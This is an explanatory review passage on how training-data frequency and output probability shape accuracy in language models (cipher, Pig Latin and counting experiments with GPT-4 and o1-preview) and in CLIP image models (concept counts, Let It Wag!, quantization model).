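By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to a product of two factors:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the coded message fits a proposed answer. The second, the output probability, is how likely the answer is as ordinary text, regardless of the coded message. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every sentence except the correct one, so the second makes no difference. But neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so when several answers seem possible, the model tends towards the one that is most probable as text.

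One of the test sentences was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja". Suppose a model gives "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own", because it sometimes confuses letters. Suppose also that "own" is 500 times as probable as "owl" at the end of that sentence. Multiplying the two factors gives relative weights of 0.9 for "owl" and 5 for "own", so the model gives the wrong word a probability of about 85%. These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did answer "own". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should look as if it calculated the two factors separately, not that it actually does so.

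The researchers expected the probability of the input to matter only when a model relies on experience with that particular input. A model may have learned the rot-13 forms of common words such as "time" from examples, without learning those of rarer words such as "emit". Uncertainty about the answer is much more common than this reliance, so they expected output probability to have the wider influence.

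### Common and rare tasks

To estimate how common each of the 25 possible shifts is, the researchers searched C4 for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and "rot13" and checked the results by hand. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people in online forums use a shift of 13 (rot13) to hide spoilers.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences encoded with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about 50% with a shift of 13. Its accuracy was below 3% for every other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift. The difficulty of counting letters can't explain this pattern, because GPT-4 decoded only 2% of sentences with a shift of 2, even though it did well with shifts of 1 and 3.

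Frequency doesn't fully explain GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers. Rot-13 was by far the most common shift in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training data may contain a different mix of documents than C4, since rot-13 appears mostly in forums and the other two shifts mostly in texts that explain ciphers. Their search also counted documents that mention a shift but contain no coded message to learn from.

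GPT-4 made different kinds of errors on common and rare shifts. Its wrong answers for rot-13 were close to the correct sentence, and its answers differed from the correct ones by 3.4 single-character edits on average. For a shift of 10, the average was 68.4 edits, and the answers were often well-known sayings. When asked to decode a sentence about a doctor of humanities, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. This fits the Bayesian argument, because a model that can barely decode the message must rely mostly on which sentences are probable as text.

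The researchers found similar differences between common and rare versions of other tasks:

| Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort in reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |
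| Translate into Pig Latin | Translate into an invented variant ending in "-uv" | 39% | 13% |

Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so pairs of numbers related by this formula appear on many web pages. The rare formula has no such use. On inputs chosen to give the same answers under both formulas, GPT-4 got 44% right with the common one and none with the rare one. The acronym test also used the same answers for both versions, so the difference in these two cases can't come from one version having more probable answers.

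Some rare versions of a task may be harder for reasons other than their rarity. Reverse alphabetical order is less natural for people too, and the second letter of a word may be harder for a model to retrieve than the first, although GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of a sample of words correctly. In C4, alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as its reverse, whereas descending order is mentioned about 1.5 times as often as ascending order. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order isn't always hard for it.

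The closest comparison involves variants of Pig Latin, a children's code in which "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". The variants differ only in the ending a speaker adds to words that begin with a vowel. The researchers found 68 descriptions or examples with "-way" in the Pile, 46 with "-ay", 26 with "-yay" and 8 with "-hay". GPT-4's accuracy in translating English into these variants rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%. The variant made no significant difference when GPT-4 translated back into English, perhaps because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

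### Probable and improbable answers

To vary the probability of the answer while keeping the task the same, the researchers used three sets of sentences. The most probable set came from recent news articles. For the middle set, they used a language model to replace some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones of the same length, turning "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?". For the least probable set, they shuffled all the words of the middle set's sentences except the first and last.

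GPT-2, an older language model, assigned the three sets of sentences average log probabilities of −58.4, −86.3 and −144.5, where a number closer to zero means more probable text. The sets had the same average length in characters and tokens, and their coded versions were about equally improbable.

GPT-4's accuracy fell with the probability of the answer on every task:

| Task | GPT-4, most probable answers | GPT-4, least probable answers |
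|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put reversed words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Form an acronym | 76% | 67% |

In article swapping, the model has to turn "In box the there was key a" into "In the box there was a key". When the sentence is shuffled, the correct answer is still nonsense, and GPT-4 often rearranged or changed other words to produce something closer to English. The acronym test used single words, from common ones like "STOPPED" to rare ones like "GAMELIN", and the likelihood of the answer had a much smaller effect.

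Another experiment examined what kinds of errors the models made, as well as how many. The researchers took the probable sentences and changed one word in each to a similar but unlikely one, as in the "owl" sentence. Both models produced the familiar word more often than the correct one. For example, GPT-4 turned "a very beige responsibility" into "a very big responsibility". A theory that shuffled sentences are just confusing wouldn't predict these particular substitutions. People might make some of them too, though the study didn't test people.

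Output probability doesn't explain every mistake. One message encoded with a shift of 2 should have been decoded as "This decision was influenced by the political climate", but GPT-4 produced a sentence about a "decryption" and a "programming language". In ordinary text, those words are less probable than the correct ones. They probably came from the prompt, which discussed ciphers.

A preference for familiar answers can also make a model look better at a procedure than it is. Given a list of 29 letters, GPT-4 answered 30. A model that gives the nearest round number whenever it is unsure will score well on lists of 30 and badly on lists of 29, even if it counts both equally poorly. In a controlled counting test, the researchers compared twelve frequent numbers with numbers at most two higher or lower, keeping the average size equal. Both models were much more accurate on the frequent numbers.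 However, all twelve were multiples of five, so this comparison can't separate the effect of frequency from that of roundness.

### Separating the answer from the question

The sets of sentences were not perfectly matched, so McCoy and colleagues also used logistic regression, which relates several properties of an item to the odds of a correct answer. For the cipher, the model was:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × output log probability + *b*₂ × input log probability + *b*₃ × input tokens + *b*₄ × output tokens + *b*₅ × characters

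Here *p* is the probability that the model decodes the sentence correctly. The coefficient *b*₁ measures how the odds of this change with output log probability when the other four properties stay the same. It was significant for both models, with *p*-values below 10⁻⁴ for GPT-3.5 and 10⁻⁷ for GPT-4. A small *p*-value doesn't imply a large effect, since the acronym effect for GPT-4 was only 9 percentage points but was significant at 10⁻⁹ because that test had 1,000 items in each condition.

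A regression can't separate two properties that nearly always vary together. The usual warning sign is a high variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of one property's variation that the others predict. The researchers accepted values up to 5 (an *R*² of 0.8), and the value for output probability in the cipher test was below 1.6. Input and output probability hardly varied together because the coded messages looked like random letters whatever the original sentence was.

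Article swapping differed in that the input and the answer contain the same words in almost the same order, so a shuffled answer comes from an input that is about equally improbable. The variance inflation factors for input and output probability were both above 10, meaning the other variables in the regression predicted more than 90% of the variation in each. After the researchers dropped input probability from the regression, output probability was highly significant, but its effect could not be separated from that of input probability.

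A further test therefore used four versions of the task, all based on the probable sentences. In two, the model had to restore a normal sentence, and in the other two, it had to start with a normal sentence and move the articles out of place.

| Change | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "for moment a" → "for a moment" | 65% | 83% |
| "for a moment" → "for moment a" | 23% | 57% |
| "a for moment" → "for a moment" | 32% | 62% |
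| "for a moment" → "a for moment" | 1% | 5% |

The first two rows use the same pair of phrases in opposite directions, and so do the last two. In both pairs, each model was more accurate when the answer was normal English. For GPT-4, the difference was 26 points in the first pair and 57 in the second. If a probable input helped more than a probable answer, accuracy would have been higher in the other direction. The order of the scrambled words also mattered, since both models did worse with "a for moment" than with "for moment a", whether it was the input or the answer.

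Rot-13 allows the same comparison because its encoding and decoding steps are identical. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the most probable sentences correctly but encoded only 21% of them. Input probability had a smaller effect, with encoding accuracy falling to 11% for the least probable sentences. GPT-4's accuracy at reversing words, writing Pig Latin or forming acronyms didn't depend significantly on the probability of the input.

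The exception was a task that no rule can solve, giving the birthdays of public figures. The researchers used four groups of people with matching birth dates. As with trivia, accuracy was higher for people mentioned more often. GPT-4 answered 99% correctly for people whose names appeared at least 2,000 times in a sample of C4, but 23% for people with 5 to 19 mentions.

### Task frequency, output probability and operand counts

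When a study finds that "rare" items are harder, "rare" can refer to any of three quantities. Task frequency is how often the training text mentions or demonstrates a procedure, such as a shift of 13. Operand counts, which Razeghi and colleagues used for multiplication, measure how often the numbers in a question appear in that text. Output probability is the probability of the correct answer, which the cipher test did not measure with a count.

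The probable sentences came from news articles published in June 2023, years after the release of GPT-2. Most of them almost certainly never appeared in its training data, so their count would have been zero. GPT-2 could still assign them a high probability because they use common words in a normal order. The shuffled sentences contained the same words as the middle set, and their lower probability came entirely from the word order. A search for single words in a corpus would have found no difference between these two sets. The controlled counting test is an exception, because the researchers used C4 to estimate how common each correct answer was.

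Task frequency and output probability can also vary independently. GPT-4 got 13% right when decoding shuffled sentences from rot-13, a common task with an improbable answer, and 2% right when decoding ordinary news sentences with a shift of 2, a rare task with a probable answer. A study that averaged over both factors might find a weak relation with either one and miss the other.

The cipher experiments make it more plausible that GPT-J multiplied better by 24 than by 23 because the products of 24 are familiar, but they don't show how much this familiarity affects accuracy in multiplication.

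The cipher results also make it less likely that GPT-4 simply memorised the items. It can't have memorised the decoded versions of sentences that were new when the researchers collected them. But its weak sensitivity to input probability suggests that it may have memorised the rot-13 forms of individual words, which it could then have joined together.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested models on unfamiliar versions of 11 tasks that models usually do well. Each version changed one of the task's normal assumptions but kept the general procedure the same. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10. To add 27 and 35, one adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so one writes 3 and carries 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. A model that ignores the instruction and works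 in base 10 will answer 62.

In another task, the models had to run or write programs in "ThonPy", a fictional language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In a third, they had to judge whether chess openings were legal with the knights' and bishops' starting positions swapped.

A model could fail such a test because it hasn't understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a simpler question to each task to check this. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. A model that correctly carries after 8 has understood the base, at least on the surface, so its addition errors need another explanation.

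Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2. On most of the altered tasks, the models did better than chance but consistently and substantially worse than on the normal versions. They concluded that the models have some general ability at these tasks but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual conditions.

As with the gap in multiplication, a drop in accuracy doesn't show that a model lacks a general method, because people who understand place value would also make more mistakes in base 9 than in base 10. The choice of tasks limits the effect of difficulty somewhat. Wu and colleagues chose bases 8, 9, 11 and 16 partly for this reason, and languages such as MATLAB and R already number lists from 1.

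They did not count how often each version appears in a corpus, but assumed that most examples in text follow the normal rules, which is hard to doubt for base 10. *Embers of Autoregression* treats their result as a special case of sensitivity to task frequency. GPT-4 did better with the Celsius formula even though it is no more "normal" than any other linear function.

### Writing out the steps

In the tests above, McCoy and colleagues asked for an immediate answer. They also had GPT-4 work through ciphers step by step, in one case converting one letter per line. This made it considerably more accurate at decoding, though it seemed to make encoding worse. With one letter per line, decoding accuracy no longer differed significantly between rot-13 and a shift of 2, but it did between rot-13 and a shift of 12. Output probability still had a highly significant effect.

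GPT-4's difficulty ratings also gave no useful warning of its errors on these tasks. The researchers collected 15 wrong answers from its chat version, on counting, article swapping and a rare cipher, and then asked it to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 10. It answered 1 every time. A system that relied on such ratings to catch errors would have missed all 15, though 15 cases are too few to measure GPT-4's calibration.

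In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues then tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. OpenAI hid the text of this reasoning but reported its length in tokens, so the researchers could measure difficulty by the number of tokens used as well as by accuracy. They repeated only some of the tasks because o1 was expensive to run.

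With o1, the difference between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with *i*, so that o1 had to compare later letters, it sorted them substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. In the cipher test, o1 did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the answers were probable sentences, but with less probable answers it did better with 13, the more common shift.

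The effect of output probability was much more persistent. On the cipher, o1's accuracy ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable, a gap of 45 points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. The odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of about 13 for o1 and 7 for GPT-4. The samples of around 100 sentences are too small to establish that the effect grew, but there is no sign that it shrank on this task. o1 also did better with probable answers on the other three tasks in the comparison: Pig Latin, article swapping and reversing words.

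On all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. It also used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, and for the rare shift than for the common one, although its accuracy was almost the same. Token counts were similar for the other three pairs of common and rare tasks. o1 may have reached the same accuracy on the rare versions by reasoning for longer, but the researchers couldn't read its hidden reasoning to check.

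McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the effect could survive training for reasoning. The model still generates its reasoning one token at a time, so each step can favour probable text. It may also consider several chains of reasoning and prefer one that ends in a plausible sentence. For example, o1 could decode "owl" correctly in one chain and then reject it in favour of "own".

These results come from a preview model released in September 2024, and stronger reasoning models may decode all of the test sentences correctly. Accuracy would then be perfect for both probable and improbable answers, so researchers would need to use harder items or compare token counts to detect any remaining effect of probability. McCoy and colleagues also propose giving models non-probabilistic components, such as a module that runs Python code. A short program shifts the letters of "owl" as reliably as those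 of "own", but the model still has to copy the result into its answer without changing it to a more probable word.

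## Image recognition and the frequency of visual concepts

Accuracy in image recognition also tends to rise with pretraining frequency. Most of the evidence comes from CLIP, a type of image-text model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. It has two networks, one that turns a picture into a vector and one that does the same for a caption. Training uses batches of picture-caption pairs and adjusts both networks so that each picture's vector is more similar to the vector of its own caption than to those of the other captions in the batch. To classify a new photograph, a researcher writes a caption for each possible class, such as "A photo of a tench" and "A photo of a goldfish", and the model's answer is the class whose caption vector is most similar to the photograph's vector. This counts as a zero-shot test because the model has not trained on the test's own labelled pictures.

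### Counting concepts in captions and pictures

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compared how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five image-text datasets with how well 34 models performed on those concepts. The concepts came from 27 test sets: 17 for classification, 2 for retrieval (finding the picture that matches a caption, or the reverse) and 8 for image generation. Most were objects, but some were scenes, such as an abbey, or activities, such as brushing teeth. Ten of the models were CLIP models trained on datasets of about 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs, and the other 24 were image generators.

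To count concepts in captions, the researchers reduced each word to its dictionary form and indexed the captions that contained it. For concepts with names of several words, they looked for captions that contained all the words in any position, so a caption about a black Lab in a winter coat could match "lab coat".

To count concepts in pictures, they used RAM++, a model that estimates the probability that a picture contains a given concept. They gave it a short description of each concept, written by GPT-4, to help with synonyms and related categories. They counted a picture as containing a concept if the probability was above 0.7. They also tried thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6, but chose the higher one because they preferred to miss some correct pictures rather than include wrong ones.

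The researchers' main measure of a concept's frequency is the number of pairs in which it appears in both the caption and the picture. The caption and the picture had no concept in common in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M, the largest dataset, and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, a collection of Flickr photographs. They also checked 200 random pairs from each of these datasets and judged 7% of the captions from LAION-400M and 40.5% of those from YFCC-15M irrelevant.

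### Accuracy at each frequency

Udandarao and colleagues found a roughly log-linear relation between a concept's pretraining frequency and model performance, for both classification and retrieval. It held when they counted only captions or only pictures, when they changed the wording of the class captions, and in models trained with two modified versions of CLIP's objective. As in the trivia studies, they plotted averages over bins.

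The researchers also reported average classification accuracy for each range of counts. These are the results for six of their ten models, where ResNet-50, ViT-B-16 and the larger ViT-L-14 are types of image network:

| Training data | Image network | 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | ResNet-50 | 5.1% | 13.9% | 20.2% | 32.9% | 44.3% |
| CC-3M | ViT-B-16 | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
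| CC-12M | ViT-B-16 | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M | ViT-B-16 | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B-16 | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| LAION-400M | ViT-L-14 | 60.4% | 58.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% | 76.7% |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on CC-3M rises 30.4 points from the 1–10 frequency range to the 1,000–10,000 range, or about 10 points for each tenfold step in frequency. The ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-400M gains 17.8 points, or about 6 per step. Its accuracy doesn't rise quite linearly with log frequency, because the three steps add 3.6, 5.2 and 9.0 points. The last step is the largest for all three LAION-400M models, but for only one of the other seven.

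The biggest differences in the table are between datasets. With the same type of network, a model trained on LAION-400M is 52% accurate on concepts with 1 to 10 matches, while a model trained on CC-3M is 39% accurate on concepts with 1,000 to 10,000. Accuracy depends on much more than the number of examples of the concept. LAION-400M contains about 125 times as many pairs as CC-3M, and pictures of other birds probably help a model recognise a rare bird.

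Among models trained on LAION-400M, the larger ViT-L-14 also scored 5 to 9 points higher than ViT-B-16 in every frequency range, with no sign that frequent concepts benefited more. In the trivia studies, by contrast, extra parameters mainly helped with popular subjects. Udandarao and colleagues leave open how model size affects the slope, and three models trained on one dataset are too few to answer the question.

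In the two Conceptual Captions datasets, CC-3M and CC-12M, accuracy dips for concepts with more than 10,000 matches. The researchers suggest two reasons. Many of the most common words, such as "watch", "fly" and "bear", have several meanings, so the counts include irrelevant pairs. Others are very broad: "dog" covers animals that look quite different from each other, and it competes with the names of individual breeds.

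### What a count of zero means

The ViT-L-14 model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified 60.4% of the images of concepts that the researchers never found in its training data. It did slightly worse, at 58.9%, on concepts they found 1 to 10 times.

Many of these zeros are probably counting errors. A pair counts only if the caption contains every word of the concept's name and the tagger's confidence score for the image meets a threshold. Few captions for a photo of a car would include a full name like "1993 Volvo 240 Sedan", and the strict threshold of 0.7 discards further examples. Like Kandpal and colleagues, Udandarao and colleagues left zero counts out of their main plots for this reason. The overall trend remained when they put them back.

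The meaning of a zero count depends on the size of the dataset. The ResNet-50 trained on CC-3M, a small dataset, has an accuracy of 5.1% on concepts with a count of zero and 13.9% on those with a count of 1 to 10, so a zero there seems to indicate that the concept is rarer or absent. With LAION-400M, accuracy is about the same for both groups. A concept that is truly absent from 400 million pairs must be extremely unusual, so a larger share of the zeros in that dataset are likely to be missed detections.

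Real generalisation could also explain some of the 60.4%. A model that has learned from captions about Volvos, sedans and cars of the 1990s may pick the right name without having trained on an example of that exact car. It may also succeed by elimination, because it only has to choose among the classes in the test. In a test with ten classes, random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

In *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) show that an image network can recognise classes without having trained on pictures of them. They removed every image of 50 classes from a small captioned version of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest failed on the missing classes. A model trained on the same images did much better when its text network came from an already trained CLIP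 model and was kept fixed. Its image network had learned to produce vectors that fitted the text network's existing arrangement of captions. The text network had learned that arrangement from a much larger dataset that included the missing classes, so only the image network had no training on them.

To find out how many zero-count concepts are truly absent from the pretraining data, someone would have to search the captions and pictures separately for a sample of them, using synonyms and a lower threshold. If accuracy stayed near 60% on the concepts that were still not found, that would be good evidence of generalisation.

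Researchers also disagree about the term "zero-shot". Udandarao and colleagues argue that CLIP's results don't amount to zero-shot generalisation, because most of the tested concepts are in the training data and accuracy depends on how often they appear. This is a fair objection to anyone who takes a high score to mean that the model can recognise things it has never encountered. But many researchers use the term only to mean that a model received no training examples from the test set, and the frequency results don't contradict that. Others use it for new combinations of familiar concepts, which Udandarao and colleagues did not study.

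### Near copies and synthetic pictures

A concept with many training pictures is also more likely to have some that closely resemble the test images. To control for this, Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained on LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates, minus the 50 million samples most similar to the test data. Removing these samples lowered accuracy substantially, but accuracy still rose log-linearly with concept frequency.

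This makes it unlikely that near copies produce the whole relation. But the ranking used similarity to ImageNet's validation images, so pictures that resembled images in the other test sets could have remained.

Another control used a model trained on SynthCI-30M, a dataset of 30 million generated pictures with generated captions. By design, its distribution of concepts differs from the one on the web. Accuracy again followed the logarithm of frequency, so the pattern doesn't depend on a peculiarity of web pages, such as careless captions for unusual objects. It could still depend on picture quality if the image generator drew common objects better than rare ones.

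Neither control changes the number of examples of one concept while keeping everything else the same. The original datasets are also too similar to separate frequency from general prominence. The correlations between their concept frequencies range from 0.63 to 0.97, even though their creators used different sources and filters. Tractors, for example, are common in all of them, and people also photograph them clearly and from many angles. A useful test would be to find concepts that are much more common in one dataset than in another of similar size, and check whether each model does better on the concepts that are more common in its own training data.

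### Weaker evidence for image generators

For the 24 image generators, Udandarao and colleagues mainly measured an aesthetics score, an automatic estimate of how attractive a picture is. The average score rose with concept frequency, though less clearly than classification accuracy did. An attractive picture of the wrong bird can get a high score, so the score is weak evidence of whether a generator can depict a concept correctly. Automatic scores for how well the picture fits the prompt showed a similar trend.

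Existing human ratings of the generated pictures gave inconsistent results, so the researchers ran a small study. They had Stable Diffusion v1.4 produce headshots of 360 public figures whose names varied in frequency in the training captions. Six volunteers compared the pictures with reference photographs and judged each one accurate, somewhat accurate or inaccurate. Three people judged 10% of the pictures, and one person judged each of the others. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of frequency. This is more direct evidence than the aesthetics scores, but it covers only faces from one generator.

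### Let It Wag!

Udandarao and colleagues then built a test called *Let It Wag!* from 290 of the least frequent concepts in their study. It contains about 130,000 photographs divided evenly among the concepts. To reduce overlap with training data, they collected only pictures dated after January 2023, then removed duplicates and checked the labels by hand.

They tested 40 CLIP models on these photographs and on ImageNet. The following results show the range:

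| Training data | Image network | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | ResNet-50 | 20.1% | 3.7% | 16.4 |
| CommonPool | ViT-B-16 | 57.8% | 21.0% | 36.8 |
| OpenAI's private data | ViT-L-14 | 75.5% | 45.3% | 30.2 |
| LAION-400M | ViT-B-16 | 67.0% | 39.1% | 27.9 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-B-32 | 66.6% | 41.8% | 24.8 |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG-14 | 80.1% | 63.5% | 16.6 |
| WebLI | SO400M | 83.4% | 67.3% | 16.1 |
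| DataComp-DFN | ViT-H-14 | 83.4% | 71.9% | 11.5 |

The paper's main text describes drops of up to 20 points, but 26 of the 40 models lose more than that. The two models with the highest ImageNet scores lose 16.1 and 11.5 points. Weak models can also have a small drop, because they have little accuracy to lose. The ResNet-50 trained on CC-3M, for example, loses 16.4 points, which is more than four-fifths of its score.

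A larger model can improve accuracy without new data. Among the models trained on LAION-2B, the largest has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest and is 13.5 points more accurate on ImageNet and 21.8 points more accurate on *Let It Wag!*. The choice of data also matters, since the DataComp-DFN model in the table is 12.9 points more accurate on the rare concepts than the LAION-2B model of the same size.

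The drop in accuracy from ImageNet to *Let It Wag!* doesn't measure the effect of rarity alone, because *Let It Wag!* contains many birds, aircraft and dog breeds that differ only in small details. Most people would also find it harder to tell a Cassin's finch from other finches than to recognise a goldfish. Some of the concepts, such as eels, ladles and letter openers, may not be rare. The count for eels is 7,907, while the median is 97.5. The paper also lists three concepts with a count of zero, although the researchers write that they removed all such concepts.

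### Do models need exponentially more data?

Because the relation is log-linear, Udandarao and colleagues conclude that models need exponentially more data on a concept to improve linearly on it. But they compared concepts with different frequencies and did not follow any one concept as its frequency increased.

A simple model with invented thresholds shows why the distinction matters. Suppose a CLIP model fails on every image of a concept until the concept's count reaches a threshold, and then gets every image right. Each concept has its own threshold, unrelated to how common the concept is. Of 600 concepts, 100 have a threshold between 1 and 10, 100 have one between 10 and 100, and so on up to a million, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. In a group of concepts that all have the same count, average accuracy is the share of thresholds that this count has reached:

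| Count | Thresholds reached | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 of 600 | 16.7% |
| 100 | 200 of 600 | 33.3% |
| 1,000 | 300 of 600 | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 400 of 600 | 66.7% |
| 100,000 | 500 of 600 | 83.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 600 of 600 | 100.0% |

Average accuracy across concepts is 100 × log₁₀(count) / 6, so every tenfold increase in count adds 16.7 points. Accuracy on a single concept instead jumps from 0% to 100% when its count reaches a threshold. If the threshold for tractors is 40 pictures, the model goes from 0% to 100% on tractors when the count rises from 30 to 50. Increasing the number of ladle pictures from 100 to 10,000 makes no difference if the threshold for ladles is 20,000.

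In this model, the slope at a given count is the share of concepts with thresholds near that count. The larger last step for the LAION-400M models would mean that more concepts have thresholds in the thousands than in the tens. A log-linear relation would mean that concepts vary greatly in how many examples they need, not that every concept improves slowly.

A model's accuracy on a real concept is unlikely to be either 0% or 100%, because it may recognise a tractor in a field but not one under snow. Accuracy on each concept could also rise gradually with the number of training pictures, and the published averages would look much the same. To tell the difference, researchers would have to train several models with different numbers of tractor pictures.

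The claim is more plausible for average accuracy across many concepts. In the invented example, raising that average by 50 points would take a thousand times as many examples of every concept. Someone who could only collect more data by crawling more of the web would face a similar problem.

The slope within one dataset seems to greatly underestimate the benefit of a larger dataset. A concept with five matches in CC-3M would have about 625 in LAION-400M if it were equally common there. At the slope for the CC-3M model with a ViT-B-16, this 125-fold increase would add about 19 points. The actual averages for these two ranges are 12.0% and 61.3%, a difference of 49 points. The comparison is rough, because the two datasets differ in composition as well as size and their concept frequencies correlate at only 0.63.

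For a rare concept, an "exponential" increase may be small in absolute terms. A hundredfold increase from 10 pictures to 1,000 requires only 990 more, which a person could collect in a day or two, while the same increase from 10,000 to a million requires 990,000 more.

### Skills learned all at once

Michaud and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for a different curve, the steady fall in a model's average error as its training data grows. In Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, the basic assumption is that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, called quanta, which a network has either learned or not learned. Some quanta are useful far more often than others. The probability that a random training example uses the *k*-th most useful quantum is proportional to

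*k*^−(α + 1)

where α is a positive number. A network learns a quantum once its training data contains τ examples that use it. With *D* examples in total, the number of quanta it has learned is then proportional to (*D*/τ)^(1/(α + 1)), and the part of the error that more data can remove falls in proportion to *D*^(−α/(α + 1)). If α is 0.4, ten times as much data lets the network learn about five times as many quanta and roughly halves the removable error.

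The researchers demonstrated this with an artificial problem made up of 500 subtasks that appeared at very different frequencies. For each subtask, a small network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. The network learned individual subtasks quite suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent, while its average error fell smoothly.

Like the invented example above, the quantization model produces a smooth average from sudden jumps, but its quanta all share the same threshold τ and differ only in frequency. If each visual concept were a single quantum, accuracy plotted against frequency would be a step, with failure at every count below τ and success above it. Explaining the gradual rise that Udandarao and colleagues found requires a further assumption, such as thresholds that differ between concepts, errors in the counts, or concepts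 that depend on several quanta.

In language models, Michaud and colleagues found evidence for the last possibility. They measured the error on individual tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. The error dropped at a single model size for some tokens, but at several sizes for most. Later theories also describe learning as less abrupt. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model accurately predicts the effect of model size but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training steps.

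### Rare names and difficult classes

A CLIP model can recognize a concept well under one name and poorly under another. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, therefore included synonyms in their counts. They asked ChatGPT for other names for each concept, searched the captions in LAION for all of them, and used another language model, Llama-2, to discard irrelevant matches, such as tiger sharks and Tiger Woods in a search for "tiger".

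Average accuracy rose strongly with these counts on ImageNet, and eight other test sets showed the same trend. Models with up to 80% accuracy on ImageNet as a whole scored below 10% on some classes, such as the night snake, one of the rarest in LAION. GPT-4V failed to recognise a night snake and DALL-E 3 failed to draw one, although newer systems may well succeed.

Parashar and colleagues then replaced each class name in the test with its most common synonym. "ATM" is about ten times as frequent in LAION as "cash machine", and classification improved with the caption "a photo of ATM". The model and the photographs stayed the same, so easier pictures or more training examples can't explain the gain. The model had already learned to recognise cash machines, but the original test used a less familiar name for them. The common name may also help by being less ambiguous, so word frequency might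 not be the only cause.

In a further test, the researchers retrieved an equal number of LAION pictures for each class, such as 500, and trained a simple linear classifier on the image vectors of an existing model, which they left unchanged. Combined with the improved captions, this classifier gave better results than earlier methods that used no labelled data from the test sets, and it took about a ten-thousandth of the training time of the previous best method. For models pretrained on LAION, the retrieved pictures were already in the pretraining data. Part of the problem with rare concepts therefore seems to lie in how the model connects vectors to names, and fixing that part doesn't take exponentially more data.

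Wen and colleagues question how strongly frequency affects CLIP, because they found only a weak correlation between the frequency of each ImageNet class and CLIP's accuracy on it. The correlation was weaker than in models trained by ordinary supervised learning, which always choose from a fixed list of labelled classes, and it weakened further as the training data grew. This is consistent with the shallower slopes for LAION-400M.

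Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that CLIP is less sensitive to class frequency than supervised models partly because it matches each picture only to the captions in the current batch, which contain a fraction of all possible classes. In their small dataset, a batch of 1,024 picture-caption pairs covered about 600 of the 1,000 classes. A picture of a rare class therefore doesn't compete with every common class at each step. When they trained a supervised model with a random subset of the classes at each step, its predictions became much less biased towards common classes. More descriptive captions and more varied pictures also made CLIP less sensitive to frequency.

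This result does not necessarily contradict the log-linear plots. Wen and colleagues computed their correlation across individual classes, while the other two teams averaged over bins, which hides most of the variation between concepts. Wen and colleagues also used simple rules to assign captions to classes, and they acknowledge that noisy or ambiguous captions could cause mistakes. Such mistakes would weaken the correlation.

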